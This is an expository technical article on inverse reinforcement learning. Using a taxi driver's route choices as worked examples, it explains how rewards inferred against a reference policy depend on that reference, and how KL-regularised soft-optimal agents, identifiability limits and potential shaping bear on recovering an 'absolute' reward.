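# Relative and absolute reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

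## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what a reference policy is

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what reward an agent is pursuing from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward function, which gives each possible step a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as it can. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 1998. He and Andrew Ng gave it an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) relates the problem to revealed preference in economics and lists uses ranging from the study of animal behaviour to robots whose designers can demonstrate a task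 but cannot write down a good reward for it.

Many methods infer a reward by comparing the agent's behaviour with some other behaviour, called the reference policy. They assign reward to an action to the extent that the agent takes it more often than the reference policy does. Such a reward is relative because it changes with the reference policy, even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. People still tend to speak of "the agent's reward" without mentioning the reference policy, and it takes some care to specify when this is justified.

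### A driver choosing among routes

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) studied taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and their set-up illustrates most of the terms used here. A state is the agent's situation, here the stretch of road the driver is on; the Pittsburgh network has more than 300,000 of them. An action is a move available in that state, here a transition at an intersection. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so π(a|s) might be 0.9 for staying on the highway at a certain junction and 0.1 for leaving it. The reward r(s, a) scores a single step. For a driver it is mostly negative, a penalty that combines time, safety, stress, fuel and wear on the car, and the penalties stop at the destination.

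An agent that plans ahead tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, called the return. This sum is often discounted, so that a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 five steps from now counts as about 5.9 today. Ziebart and colleagues did not discount rewards because taxi trips end.

They had GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, but they did not have the costs behind the drivers' choices of route. To infer those costs, they fitted weights on road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn, then tested the fitted model on held-out trips. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. They reported the learned costs in seconds,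 including a fixed 1.4 seconds for each road segment, but they chose this scale by convention, setting interstate driving at 65 miles per hour and scaling everything else to match.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities come up constantly, and a junction with two actions, highway and back road, illustrates both. All logarithms are natural.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the expected value of −log π, which for one state comes to

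H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

A driver who flips a coin has entropy −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, the maximum for two actions. A driver who takes the highway nine times in ten has entropy −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.325, and one who always takes it has entropy zero. With n actions the maximum is log n, and only the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability, reaches it.

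KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one policy lies from another. It is the average log-ratio of the two, with the average taken under the policy that comes first:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/μ(a)].

If π is the nine-in-ten driver and μ is the coin-flipper, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368. If μ is instead the average local driver, who takes the highway eight times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037, about a tenth as much, even though π's behaviour is the same. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies, since the coin-flipper's divergence from the nine-in-ten driver is 0.511 rather than 0.368.

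When μ is uniform over n actions, log μ(a) equals −log n for every action, so KL(π‖μ) = log n − H(π). This is the amount by which the policy's entropy falls short of its maximum, log n. For the nine-in-ten driver it is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, as before.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose an observer knows the driver's policy perfectly: at this junction, always the highway. It seems to follow that the driver likes the highway. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it doesn't. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns a reward into a policy, biases and blunders included. The observer sees only the output. They then exhibit pairs that all produce the observed driver exactly:

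- a greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for the highway and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, together with the same reward multiplied by −1;
- an indifferent planner, which takes the highway whatever the reward is, together with a reward of zero everywhere.

For any reward, some planner turns it into the observed policy. More data doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows everything about the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out implausible ones, such as the anti-greedy driver. The degenerate planner-reward pairs are among the simplest available, and flipping the sign of both planner and reward leaves the complexity about the same. Inferring the reward therefore requires an assumption about how the agent chooses that doesn't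 come from the data.

Skalse calls that assumption the behavioural model and names three standard ones. The first assumes that the agent is optimal. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the agent maximises return plus a bonus for randomising. Optimality works poorly for the inverse problem. As Ziebart and colleagues point out, a reward of zero makes every route optimal, and if a driver takes a bad turn once a month, that counts as evidence that the turn was as good as any other. Gleave and Toyer say the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that no record of behaviour is impossible under the model.

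The reward an observer infers depends on how they assume drivers choose, as a small example from Ziebart and colleagues shows. Three routes lead from A to B. One is separate from the start, and the other two share a first leg before they fork. If all three are equally good and drivers choose among whole routes, each route gets a third of the traffic. If drivers choose turn by turn, the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Suppose an observer counts 50 cars on the separate route and 25 on each of the others. Under the turn-by-turn model, these counts imply that the routes are equally good. Under the whole-route model, in which probability is proportional to the exponential of reward, the same counts imply that the separate route's reward is higher by log 2 ≈ 0.69.

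A behavioural model lets us draw inferences about a reward from behaviour, but many rewards can still fit the same policy. Both the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) start from this problem. The model is also unlikely to be true, because human mistakes are systematic rather than random. Skalse finds that even a mild error about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to new states, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

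### The soft-optimal agent

The model that matters most from here on generalises the entropy bonus. The agent wants reward, but it pays a price for departing from some reference policy μ, and it picks the policy π with the best balance. For a single choice it maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖μ),

where E[r] is the expected reward under π. The policy that wins is the soft-optimal policy. The number β, the temperature, is the weight on staying close to μ. When β is tiny the agent goes for the best action almost every time; when β is huge it hardly moves from the reference. Over many steps, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, write the same thing as a discounted sum, with the reward minus the weighted divergence at each step.

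Give the highway a reward of 1 and the back road 0, set β = 1, and let μ be the coin flip:

| Share of trips by highway | Expected reward | KL from the coin flip | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.110 | 0.620 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The best policy takes the highway about 73% of the time. Always taking it would earn more reward, but the increase would be smaller than the added divergence penalty. If μ is instead the local average of 80% highway, the best share rises to about 92% with the same reward and temperature. So an observer who sees a driver take the highway 92% of the time can't tell how much the driver values it without first choosing μ.

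With a uniform reference, the identity from the last subsection turns the objective into E[r] + β H(π) − β log n. The final term doesn't depend on π, which is why Galashov and colleagues say that a uniform reference recovers the entropy-bonus objective up to a constant. Gleave and Toyer's demonstrator is therefore a soft-optimal agent with a uniform reference. Any agent with an entropy bonus has this reference, even though it doesn't appear in the notation.

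### What the reference can stand for

Writers also call μ a prior, a base policy, a baseline or a default, and these names suggest different ideas of what it is.

The reference policy can stand for random behaviour. The simplest example is the uniform policy, which chooses every action with equal probability, but "random" often has a looser meaning. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023), which coined the term "relative reward function" for a pair of diffusion models, compares agents that head for one fixed spot in a maze with a base model of undirected behaviour. The base model was trained on trips between start and goal positions drawn uniformly at random, so it describes purposeful movement through the corridors without favouring any destination.

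The reference policy can stand for habit. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) uses the phrase "default or habitual policy", and *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) builds a theory of psychology on the same arrangement, in which one network seeks reward while staying near the behaviour of a second, simpler one. On this reading, the divergence measures the real effort of overriding automatic behaviour. The idea has a precedent in control theory. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) credits Emanuel Todorov with a formulation in which the cost of control is the divergence between how the world moves with the controller and how it would move without it.

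The reference policy can be an earlier or weaker version of the agent. Galashov and colleagues note that some training methods penalise each new policy for differing from an older copy of itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation by a language model as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is not given. The model before a round of training is then an obvious reference policy.

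A reference policy can also be an average over a population or over goals. Galashov and colleagues obtain such an average by withholding information from the default policy. If the default policy isn't given the agent's goal, it can at best learn the average behaviour across all the histories that give it the same input. For taxis, a default policy that isn't given the destination would learn what drivers generally do at each junction.

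Galashov and colleagues find the uniform choice hard to justify when there are very many actions. Most sequences of tokens are gibberish, for example, and most settings of a robot's joints make it fall over. The notation is the same whether the reference is a habit or a population average, but a habit belongs to the agent, and if the theory is right, the agent incurs a penalty for departing from it. A population average is usually a comparison chosen by the observer, and a driver may feel no pull towards what other drivers do. In that case the soft-optimal model describes the comparison well enough, but it is a doubtful account of how the driver decides.

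### What "absolute" might mean

Suppose the driver who takes the highway 90% of the time lives in an area where drivers take it 95% of the time. This driver favours the highway compared with a coin flip, but leans towards the back road compared with the neighbours. Both statements are correct, and someone who asks for the driver's absolute reward wants something that doesn't reverse when the comparison changes. At least three different things could satisfy them.

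(a) They might want the reward inferred relative to a uniform reference policy. A uniform policy favours no action, so they can state the reward without mentioning the reference, much as people give a mountain's height without adding "above sea level".

(b) They might want a reward whose sign shows whether an action is good or bad. Nuti and colleagues' relative reward has no such meaningful zero, since it is unique only up to an additive constant. Adding a constant to both options changes nothing for a driver who must pick one of two roads, but it can change the behaviour of an agent that can decide when to stop. In a toy task from *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022), each step has a penalty of 0.05, so the agent ought to finish quickly. An entropy bonus of about 0.7, weighted by 0.2, adds roughly 0.14 per step, and the agent learns to avoid ending the episode. If the designers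 had penalised divergence from a uniform policy instead, the extra constant, −β log n, would have cancelled this bonus and removed the incentive to keep going.

(c) They might want the agent's own reward, which would predict what it does elsewhere, say after a bridge closes. Skalse distinguishes this aim from imitation, where the inferred reward need not match anyone's intentions as long as the copy behaves well. He finds that the standard models leave too much ambiguity to guarantee transfer to new environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reach a related conclusion. Their remedy is to observe behaviour under the same reward with two distinct discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

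From here on, "absolute reward" means only (a). Of the three, only (a) depends on the reference policy alone, so it is the one that a condition on the reference, such as high entropy, might guarantee. Whether an absolute reward also has a meaningful zero or supports predictions about new circumstances has to be checked case by case.

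## The reward as a logarithm of the ratio between two policies

For a single choice, the soft-optimal policy has an exact formula, and solving it for the reward gives the relative reward. The derivation uses the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same.

### From reward to policy

The agent picks π to maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a)/μ(a)].

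Write r(a) as β log exp(r(a)/β), which leaves its value alone, and gather everything under one logarithm:

−β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / (μ(a) exp(r(a)/β))].

This is almost −β times a KL divergence. The trouble is that the numbers μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't a policy. Call their sum Z:

Z = Σ μ(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Dividing each number by Z gives a proper policy, π*(a) = μ(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z, and the objective becomes

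β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The agent has no influence on the first term. The second is at best zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. The soft-optimal policy is therefore

π(a) = μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

and the best value the agent can reach is β log Z. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives this argument for a uniform reference. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, state the solution for any reference.

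The agent starts from the reference probabilities, multiplies each by the exponential of its reward, and rescales. For the driver with a reward of 1 for the highway, 0 for the back road, β = 1 and a 50/50 reference, Z = 0.5e + 0.5 ≈ 1.859. The highway's share is then 0.5e/1.859 ≈ 0.731, and log Z ≈ 0.620, the highest objective in the earlier table. The arithmetic is easier with odds, because a reward difference of 1 multiplies the reference odds by e ≈ 2.72. A driver who starts from 80% highway, or 4 to 1, ends at about 10.9 to 1, which is 92%.

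Ortega and Braun also explain why a logarithm appears. They ask for a measure of desirability that depends only on how probable a choice is, rises with that probability, and adds up when one choice narrows down another. Probabilities multiply in that case, and only a multiple of the logarithm turns products into sums. Their axioms do not fix the multiple, which plays the role of β. The name "temperature" comes from the physics they borrow. Squeezing a gas particle into a smaller part of its box takes work proportional to the temperature times the logarithm of the ratio of volumes, and they give a move away from a default policy a penalty of the same form.

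### From policy back to reward

An observer wants to go the other way. Divide the formula by μ(a), take logarithms and multiply by β:

r(a) = β log [π(a)/μ(a)] + β log Z.

The observer can compute the ratio π(a)/μ(a) from the two policies. The remaining quantities, β and Z, are not in the behaviour.

The temperature β is an unknown scale. The policy depends on the reward only through r(a)/β, so a driver with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 10 and 0 and β = 10. The second driver may care ten times as much about the highway and also find it ten times as hard to depart from the reference, or may just measure reward in smaller units. Levine likewise observes that one can always multiply 1/β into the reward.

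The observer cannot calculate the shift β log Z, because Z depends on the rewards the observer is trying to find. But the shift is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice probabilities. For example, adding 10 to both of the driver's rewards multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(10/β), so the factor cancels when the formula divides by Z.

The relative reward, β log(π/μ), leaves out the shift. For the driver who takes the highway 73% of the time, it is log(0.731/0.5) ≈ 0.38 for the highway and log(0.269/0.5) ≈ −0.62 for the back road. The rewards that produced the behaviour were 1 and 0, so the relative reward preserves their difference but not their values. A relative reward of zero means that the agent takes an action as often as the reference policy does, and a negative value means that it takes the action less often.

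With more than one state, each state has its own Z, so the shift can vary from state to state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the full set of rewards consistent with a given policy.

The formula also fails when either policy gives an action zero probability. If the reference policy never takes an action, no finite reward can make the agent take it, so *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) has to assume that the agent never takes such actions. If the agent never takes an action that the reference policy does take, the relative reward is minus infinity. An observer who has watched twenty trips, all by highway, should therefore give the back road a probability above zero.

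In a single choice, a new agent trained on the relative reward with the same reference and temperature copies the old policy exactly, because training reverses the calculation that produced the reward. The reward adds no information about the choice beyond what the two policies already contain. It becomes useful when the setup changes. For example, halving the temperature squares the factor e in the driver's odds, which raises the highway's share from 73% to 88%.

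### The uniform reference, and a use for it in robotics

If μ is uniform over n actions, μ(a) is 1/n and the formula becomes

r(a) = β log π(a) + β log n + β log Z.

The last two terms are the same for every action, so the reward is β log π(a) plus a constant. This is the maximum-entropy reward, which is higher for actions the agent takes more often.

Watson and colleagues build a learning method on this formula. They first train a policy to imitate demonstrations, which is called behavioural cloning, then define a reward as the log-ratio of the cloned policy to a uniform one. They use reinforcement learning to improve the policy on that reward. The cloned policy is already optimal for this reward when training starts, whereas methods that start from a randomly initialised reward tend to destroy the cloned behaviour before they improve on it.

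Their design depends on which actions get zero reward. In a state that the demonstrations cover, demonstrated actions should get a positive reward and other actions a negative one. In an unfamiliar state, every action should get zero, so the designers make the network's policy fall back to the uniform reference there. The missing shift caused trouble on tasks where the robot must reach a goal and stop, because the rewards were mostly positive and so discouraged finishing, as the entropy bonus did in the earlier toy task. Mostly positive rewards are unsurprising, because the relative reward averaged over the agent's own choices equals β KL(π‖μ), which is never negative.

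In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) apply the same reward, again with a uniform reference, to pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots. They freeze pi-0.5, train a small policy beside it and average the two actions. The combination succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated manipulation tasks, and on a real robot arm it learned a task in under 30 minutes of practice. When the small policy learned only corrections to pi-0.5, the log-ratio made a poor reward. The log-ratio depends on a good estimate of π, and they think such a policy mostly models pi-0.5's approximation errors rather than the demonstrated behaviour.

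### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) explicitly introduced the reference policy to inverse reinforcement learning in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ("relative entropy" is another name for KL divergence). They wanted a method that didn't need a model of how actions lead to new states. Most earlier methods needed one, including the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi drivers, but for many robots nobody has a good model.

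Their model describes whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. A trajectory has features, such as how often the car leaves the track, and the reward is a weighted sum of these with unknown weights θ. Let Q(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ when a baseline policy is in control. Boularias and colleagues look for the distribution P that stays as close to Q as possible, in the sense of minimising KL(P‖Q), while its average features match the demonstrator's. The match need not be exact. They allow a tolerance for each feature, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The solution is

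P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where θ·f(τ) is the trajectory's total reward.

This is the soft-optimal formula with trajectories in place of actions and β = 1. The soft-optimal agent has a known reward and is penalised for divergence, whereas here the reward is unknown and the observer minimises divergence subject to matching features. Watson and colleagues point out that both solutions have the form of a reference multiplied by an exponential. In the feature-matching problem, the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the constraints. A feature gets a large weight if the baseline has to change a lot to match the demonstrator on it, and a weight of zero if the baseline already matches. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal, because the method uses only average features.

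To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares the demonstrator's average features with those that P predicts, and adjusts θ to reduce the difference. If the demonstrator leaves the track less often than P predicts, the weight on leaving the track goes down. Computing P's prediction directly would require the missing model, because Q depends on how the car responds to the controls. Boularias and colleagues instead sample trajectories from any convenient policy and reweight them. Each sample counts in proportion to exp(θ·f(τ)) times the ratio of its actions' probability under the baseline to their probability under the sampling policy. The probabilities of the car's responses appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the full expression, so they cancel.

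They tested the method on three problems:

- On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and ten demonstrations, it recovered a reward close to the expert's. So did the maximum-entropy method with a learned model, which had been given the list of possible next states and had to estimate only how often actions succeed.
- On a 50 × 50 grid with random starting points, the maximum-entropy method missed the high reward at the goal, and its policies earned an average reward of about zero. The learned model was too inaccurate. The new method found a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and ten further trajectories sampled at random.
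- For ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, they recorded 17 human movements and used ten as demonstrations, with 290 features. In simulation, policies trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories. A rival method adapted to work without a model needed more.

The grid result is good evidence that a bad model can ruin an inferred reward. But none of the three experiments compares one baseline policy with another, so they don't show how much the learned weights depend on the baseline. The published abstract has "baseline policy" where the version on Boularias and colleagues' institute page has "uniform policy". This difference hardly matters for imitation, but it matters a good deal for reading the weights as the player's preferences.

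### Trading reward for reference

Suppose an agent has reward r and reference μ₁, and an observer insists on describing it with a different reference, μ₂, that allows the same actions. Multiplying and dividing by μ₂ gives

μ₁(a) exp(r(a)/β) = μ₂(a) exp( [r(a) + β log(μ₁(a)/μ₂(a))] / β ).

Before dividing by Z, the left side is the soft-optimal policy for reward r and reference μ₁, and the right side is the soft-optimal policy for a new reward and reference μ₂. So reward r with reference μ₁ produces the same behaviour as reward r + β log(μ₁/μ₂) with reference μ₂.

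Putting the new reward and reference into the original objective gives every policy the same score as before, so the two descriptions share an optimal policy and assign the same loss to every other policy. The driver in the earlier example has a reference of 80% highway and a reward difference of 1, and takes the highway 92% of the time. Switching to a coin-flip reference adds log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 to the highway's reward and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 to the back road's, which raises the difference to about 2.39. At this junction, a driver with a strong highway habit and a mild preference for the highway is therefore indistinguishable from a driver with no habit and a strong preference.

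Levine uses a version of this rule to justify assuming a uniform reference. He argues that the assumption loses no generality, because any other reference can go into the reward instead. Ortega and Braun write the same rule as a sum, in which the agent's final utility is an initial utility, α times the log of the starting policy (α is their β), plus the utility the new task adds. Levine is right if the aim is to describe all the behaviour the model can produce. But if the aim is to learn what the agent wants, moving the reference into the reward is a problem, because the reward then no longer distinguishes what the agent wants from what it is used to.

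If the reference is unknown, the demonstrations can't restore that distinction. For any finite reward r, setting μ proportional to π(a) exp(−r(a)/β) makes the observed policy soft-optimal. The driver who takes the highway 90% of the time might prefer the back road by a margin of 1 and have a reference of 96% highway. Or the reference might equal the driver's policy, in which case the relative reward is zero everywhere and the driver is indifferent between the routes and following habit. This is a smaller form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the planner is always soft-optimal but a free choice of reference still lets every finite reward fit.

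Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, acknowledge this limit, writing that demonstrations alone cannot uniquely separate an unknown reference from the reward without further assumptions. They also tried their own method with two references on three simulated walking and swimming tasks. One was uniform; the other was a bell-shaped distribution from a network that they had frozen beforehand and never fitted to the demonstrations. They report the average return in each case:

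| Task | Uniform reference | Bell-shaped reference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 | 208 | 316 |
| Walker | 4,933 | 4,722 | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 | 3,868 | 4,098 |

Neither reference gives better results throughout. By the exchange rule, both columns would show the same policy if the reward were recovered perfectly and the policy then trained against the same reference. The gaps must therefore come from estimation errors or from a change of reference between the two steps. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues train the final policy with an entropy bonus, which amounts to using a uniform reference. If they did the same here, the policies in the bell-shaped column were trained against a different reference from the one used to recover their rewards.

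Watson and colleagues make this switch deliberately. Their reward compares the cloned policy with a uniform one, but policies diverged when fine-tuned against the uniform reference, so they penalised departures from the cloned policy instead. In a single choice, this counts the demonstrator's preference twice, once in the reward and once in the reference. At equal temperatures, the driver who chose the preferred action 73% of the time would now choose it 88% of the time. This does no harm if the demonstrator's favourite action is the best one, and the aim was to improve on the demonstrations anyway.

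The exchange rule also gives the error when an observer assumes the wrong reference policy. Apart from the constant shift, the inferred reward for each action is off by β log(μ_true/μ_assumed). If the observer assumes that the reference takes an action one time in a thousand, but it really takes it one time in a hundred, the inferred reward for that action is too high by about 2.3β. Skalse derives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard behavioural model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

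Estimating the reference from data doesn't always help, because the estimate can be worst where its logarithm is largest in magnitude. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural-network policies to demonstrations for use as references. Away from the demonstrated states, where the policies should have been highly uncertain, they put almost all their probability on a single action. The study was about how such references destabilise training, not about inferring rewards, but the same log μ appears in the relative reward, so this false certainty would produce enormous rewards for any action to which the network gave almost no probability.

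### One expert and three references

Suppose an expert driver chooses routes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The table gives each route's relative reward, with β = 1, against a uniform, a nearly uniform and a lopsided reference policy.

| Route | Expert's policy | Reference (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | Reference (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | Reference (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
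| A | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.76 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.22 | −0.18 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.92 | −0.88 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.92 | −0.88 | 0.69 |

The uniform and nearly uniform references put the routes in the same order, with A first, B second, and C and D tied for last. Route A's lead over B is slightly smaller against the nearly uniform reference (0.94) than against the uniform one (1.10). A later section covers how close to uniform a reference must be for the orders to match.

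Against the lopsided reference, the expert's favourite route, A, gets the lowest reward. The expert takes A three times as often as B, but the reference takes A eight times as often as B, so the expert avoids A relative to the reference. Routes B, C and D tie because the expert takes each of them twice as often as the reference does. The reward doesn't reflect the expert's preference for B over C, because the reference takes those two routes in the same proportion.

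Both columns are correct, each relative to its own reference policy. The uniform column gives the reward that would make an agent with no prior preference among the routes behave like the expert, and for that agent A has to be the best route. The lopsided column gives the reward that must be added to explain the expert's behavior if drivers in the area already take A 80% of the time, and this added reward makes A less attractive. The exchange rule converts one column into the other. For A, adding log(0.8/0.25) ≈ 1.16 to −0.29 gives 0.88 when rounded after the addition, and the other routes convert in the same way.

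A reward can produce the wrong policy when it is paired with a different reference from the one used to compute it. Suppose an engineer trains a new agent on the rewards from the lopsided column with an ordinary entropy bonus, whose reference is uniform. The agent takes A only 11% of the time and each other route about 30% of the time. If the engineer instead trains on the uniform column against the lopsided reference, the agent takes A 94% of the time. The expert takes A 60% of the time, so neither agent matches the expert, even though both rewards were computed correctly from the expert's exact policy.

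Which column to use depends on whether the lopsided reference is the expert's own habit or an average of other drivers. If it is the expert's habit and the soft-optimal model holds, the lopsided column is the better guide to what the expert wants, and an expert who lost the habit would behave like the first of those two agents. If it is only an average of other drivers, the expert would take the same route even after those drivers moved away.

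## Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

When a driver makes one choice and the trip ends, an observer can work out the driver's reward except for the scale β and one constant. When the driver plans ahead, the observer can work out much less, because a road can be attractive either because it is pleasant to drive or because it leads somewhere good, and the driver's choices depend only on the two combined.

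### The soft Bellman equations

The value of a state, V(s), is the best objective the agent can reach from s onwards, counting both rewards and KL penalties. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state the soft Bellman equations that connect these values for any reference policy (their β is the inverse of the temperature used here):

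Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = β log Σ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β)

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over its possible values. The last two lines are the single-choice formulas with Q in place of the reward and V in place of β log Z. The equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1, because each round of computing the left-hand sides from the right-hand sides multiplies any error by at most γ.

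To go from behaviour back to reward, take logarithms in the third equation and replace Q using the first:

r(s, a) = β log [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The first term is the relative reward. The observer can't calculate V for the same reason that they can't calculate Z in a single choice. For a uniform reference, Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state, and that each V gives exactly one reward that fits the policy. Adamczyk and colleagues extend the result to other references.

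To prove this, let v be any function and define a reward by the formula above with v in place of V. Suppose v is the value function for this reward. The first equation then gives Q(s, a) = β log(π/μ) + v(s). Substituting this into the second gives v(s) + β log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v is the value function, and the third equation returns the observed policy.

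With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n unknowns remain. An observer who knew exactly how a driver behaves on the Pittsburgh road network would still have more than 300,000 unknowns.

The relative reward β log(π/μ) is the member of this set with V = 0 everywhere. Every next state is therefore worth the same, so an agent with this reward never needs to plan. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the zero value function to show that fitting such a reward amounts to ordinary maximum-likelihood imitation. Cao and colleagues make the related criticism that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator.

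### Potential shaping on a three-state trip

The free part of the formula has a name in reinforcement learning. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for every step to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over an endless trip that starts in s₀, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)], and so on. The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every plan the agent might follow from s₀. (Trips that can stop at different times need more care, and a later section covers them.) The term V(s) − γE[V(s′)] in the consistent set is shaping with Φ = −V, so all the rewards that fit one policy are shaped versions of each other.

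Suppose a driver's trip has three states: home, a bridge, and work. From home, the driver can go directly to work through heavy traffic for a reward of −3, or drive to the bridge for −1 and then to work for another −1. At work, the driver stays put and receives zero reward from then on. We set γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and the reference policy chooses each road from home with probability 0.5. The table shows this reward, two versions of it shaped by a potential that is nonzero only at the bridge, and the relative reward.

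| | Original reward | Φ(bridge) = 10 | Φ(bridge) = −10 | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | −1 | 8 | −10 | 0.41 |
| Home to work | −3 | −3 | −3 | −0.69 |
| Bridge to work | −1 | −11 | 9 | 0 |
| Staying at work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return by the bridge route | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 | 0.41 |
| Trips by the bridge, γ = 0.9 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Trips by the bridge, γ = 0.5 | 82% | 99.6% | 8% | 75% |

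The second column describes someone who loves getting onto the bridge and hates leaving it, and the third describes someone with the opposite tastes. Both take the bridge on 75% of trips, like the original driver, because the total reward for the bridge route is 1.1 higher than for the direct road in every column. The relative reward is the original reward shaped by its own value function, which is −2.31 at home, −1 on the bridge and 0 at work. It assigns all the reward to the choice of route at home, so the drive from the bridge to work gets zero.

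Ng and colleagues proved their result for agents that always take the best action. Adamczyk and colleagues prove the counterpart for soft-optimal agents with any reference. They show that if the reference and temperature stay fixed, shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the policy unchanged. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the same finding to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar published it in 2002, well before it appeared in inverse reinforcement learning.

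### Ranking policies without knowing the reward

This ambiguity is less harmful than one might expect from 300,000 free numbers. Skalse proves that two rewards put all policies in the same order, by expected discounted return, exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. These are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution over next states. Redistribution matters when the reward depends on where the agent lands. Suppose a road leads to a green light or a red light with equal probability. A reward of zero in both cases has the same average as a reward of 5 for green and −5 for red, and the driver, who can't control the lights, should treat the two rewards alike. Redistribution also allows any reward for a step that never happens, such as driving through a closed barrier, so the data don't determine the reward for that step if the barrier opens.

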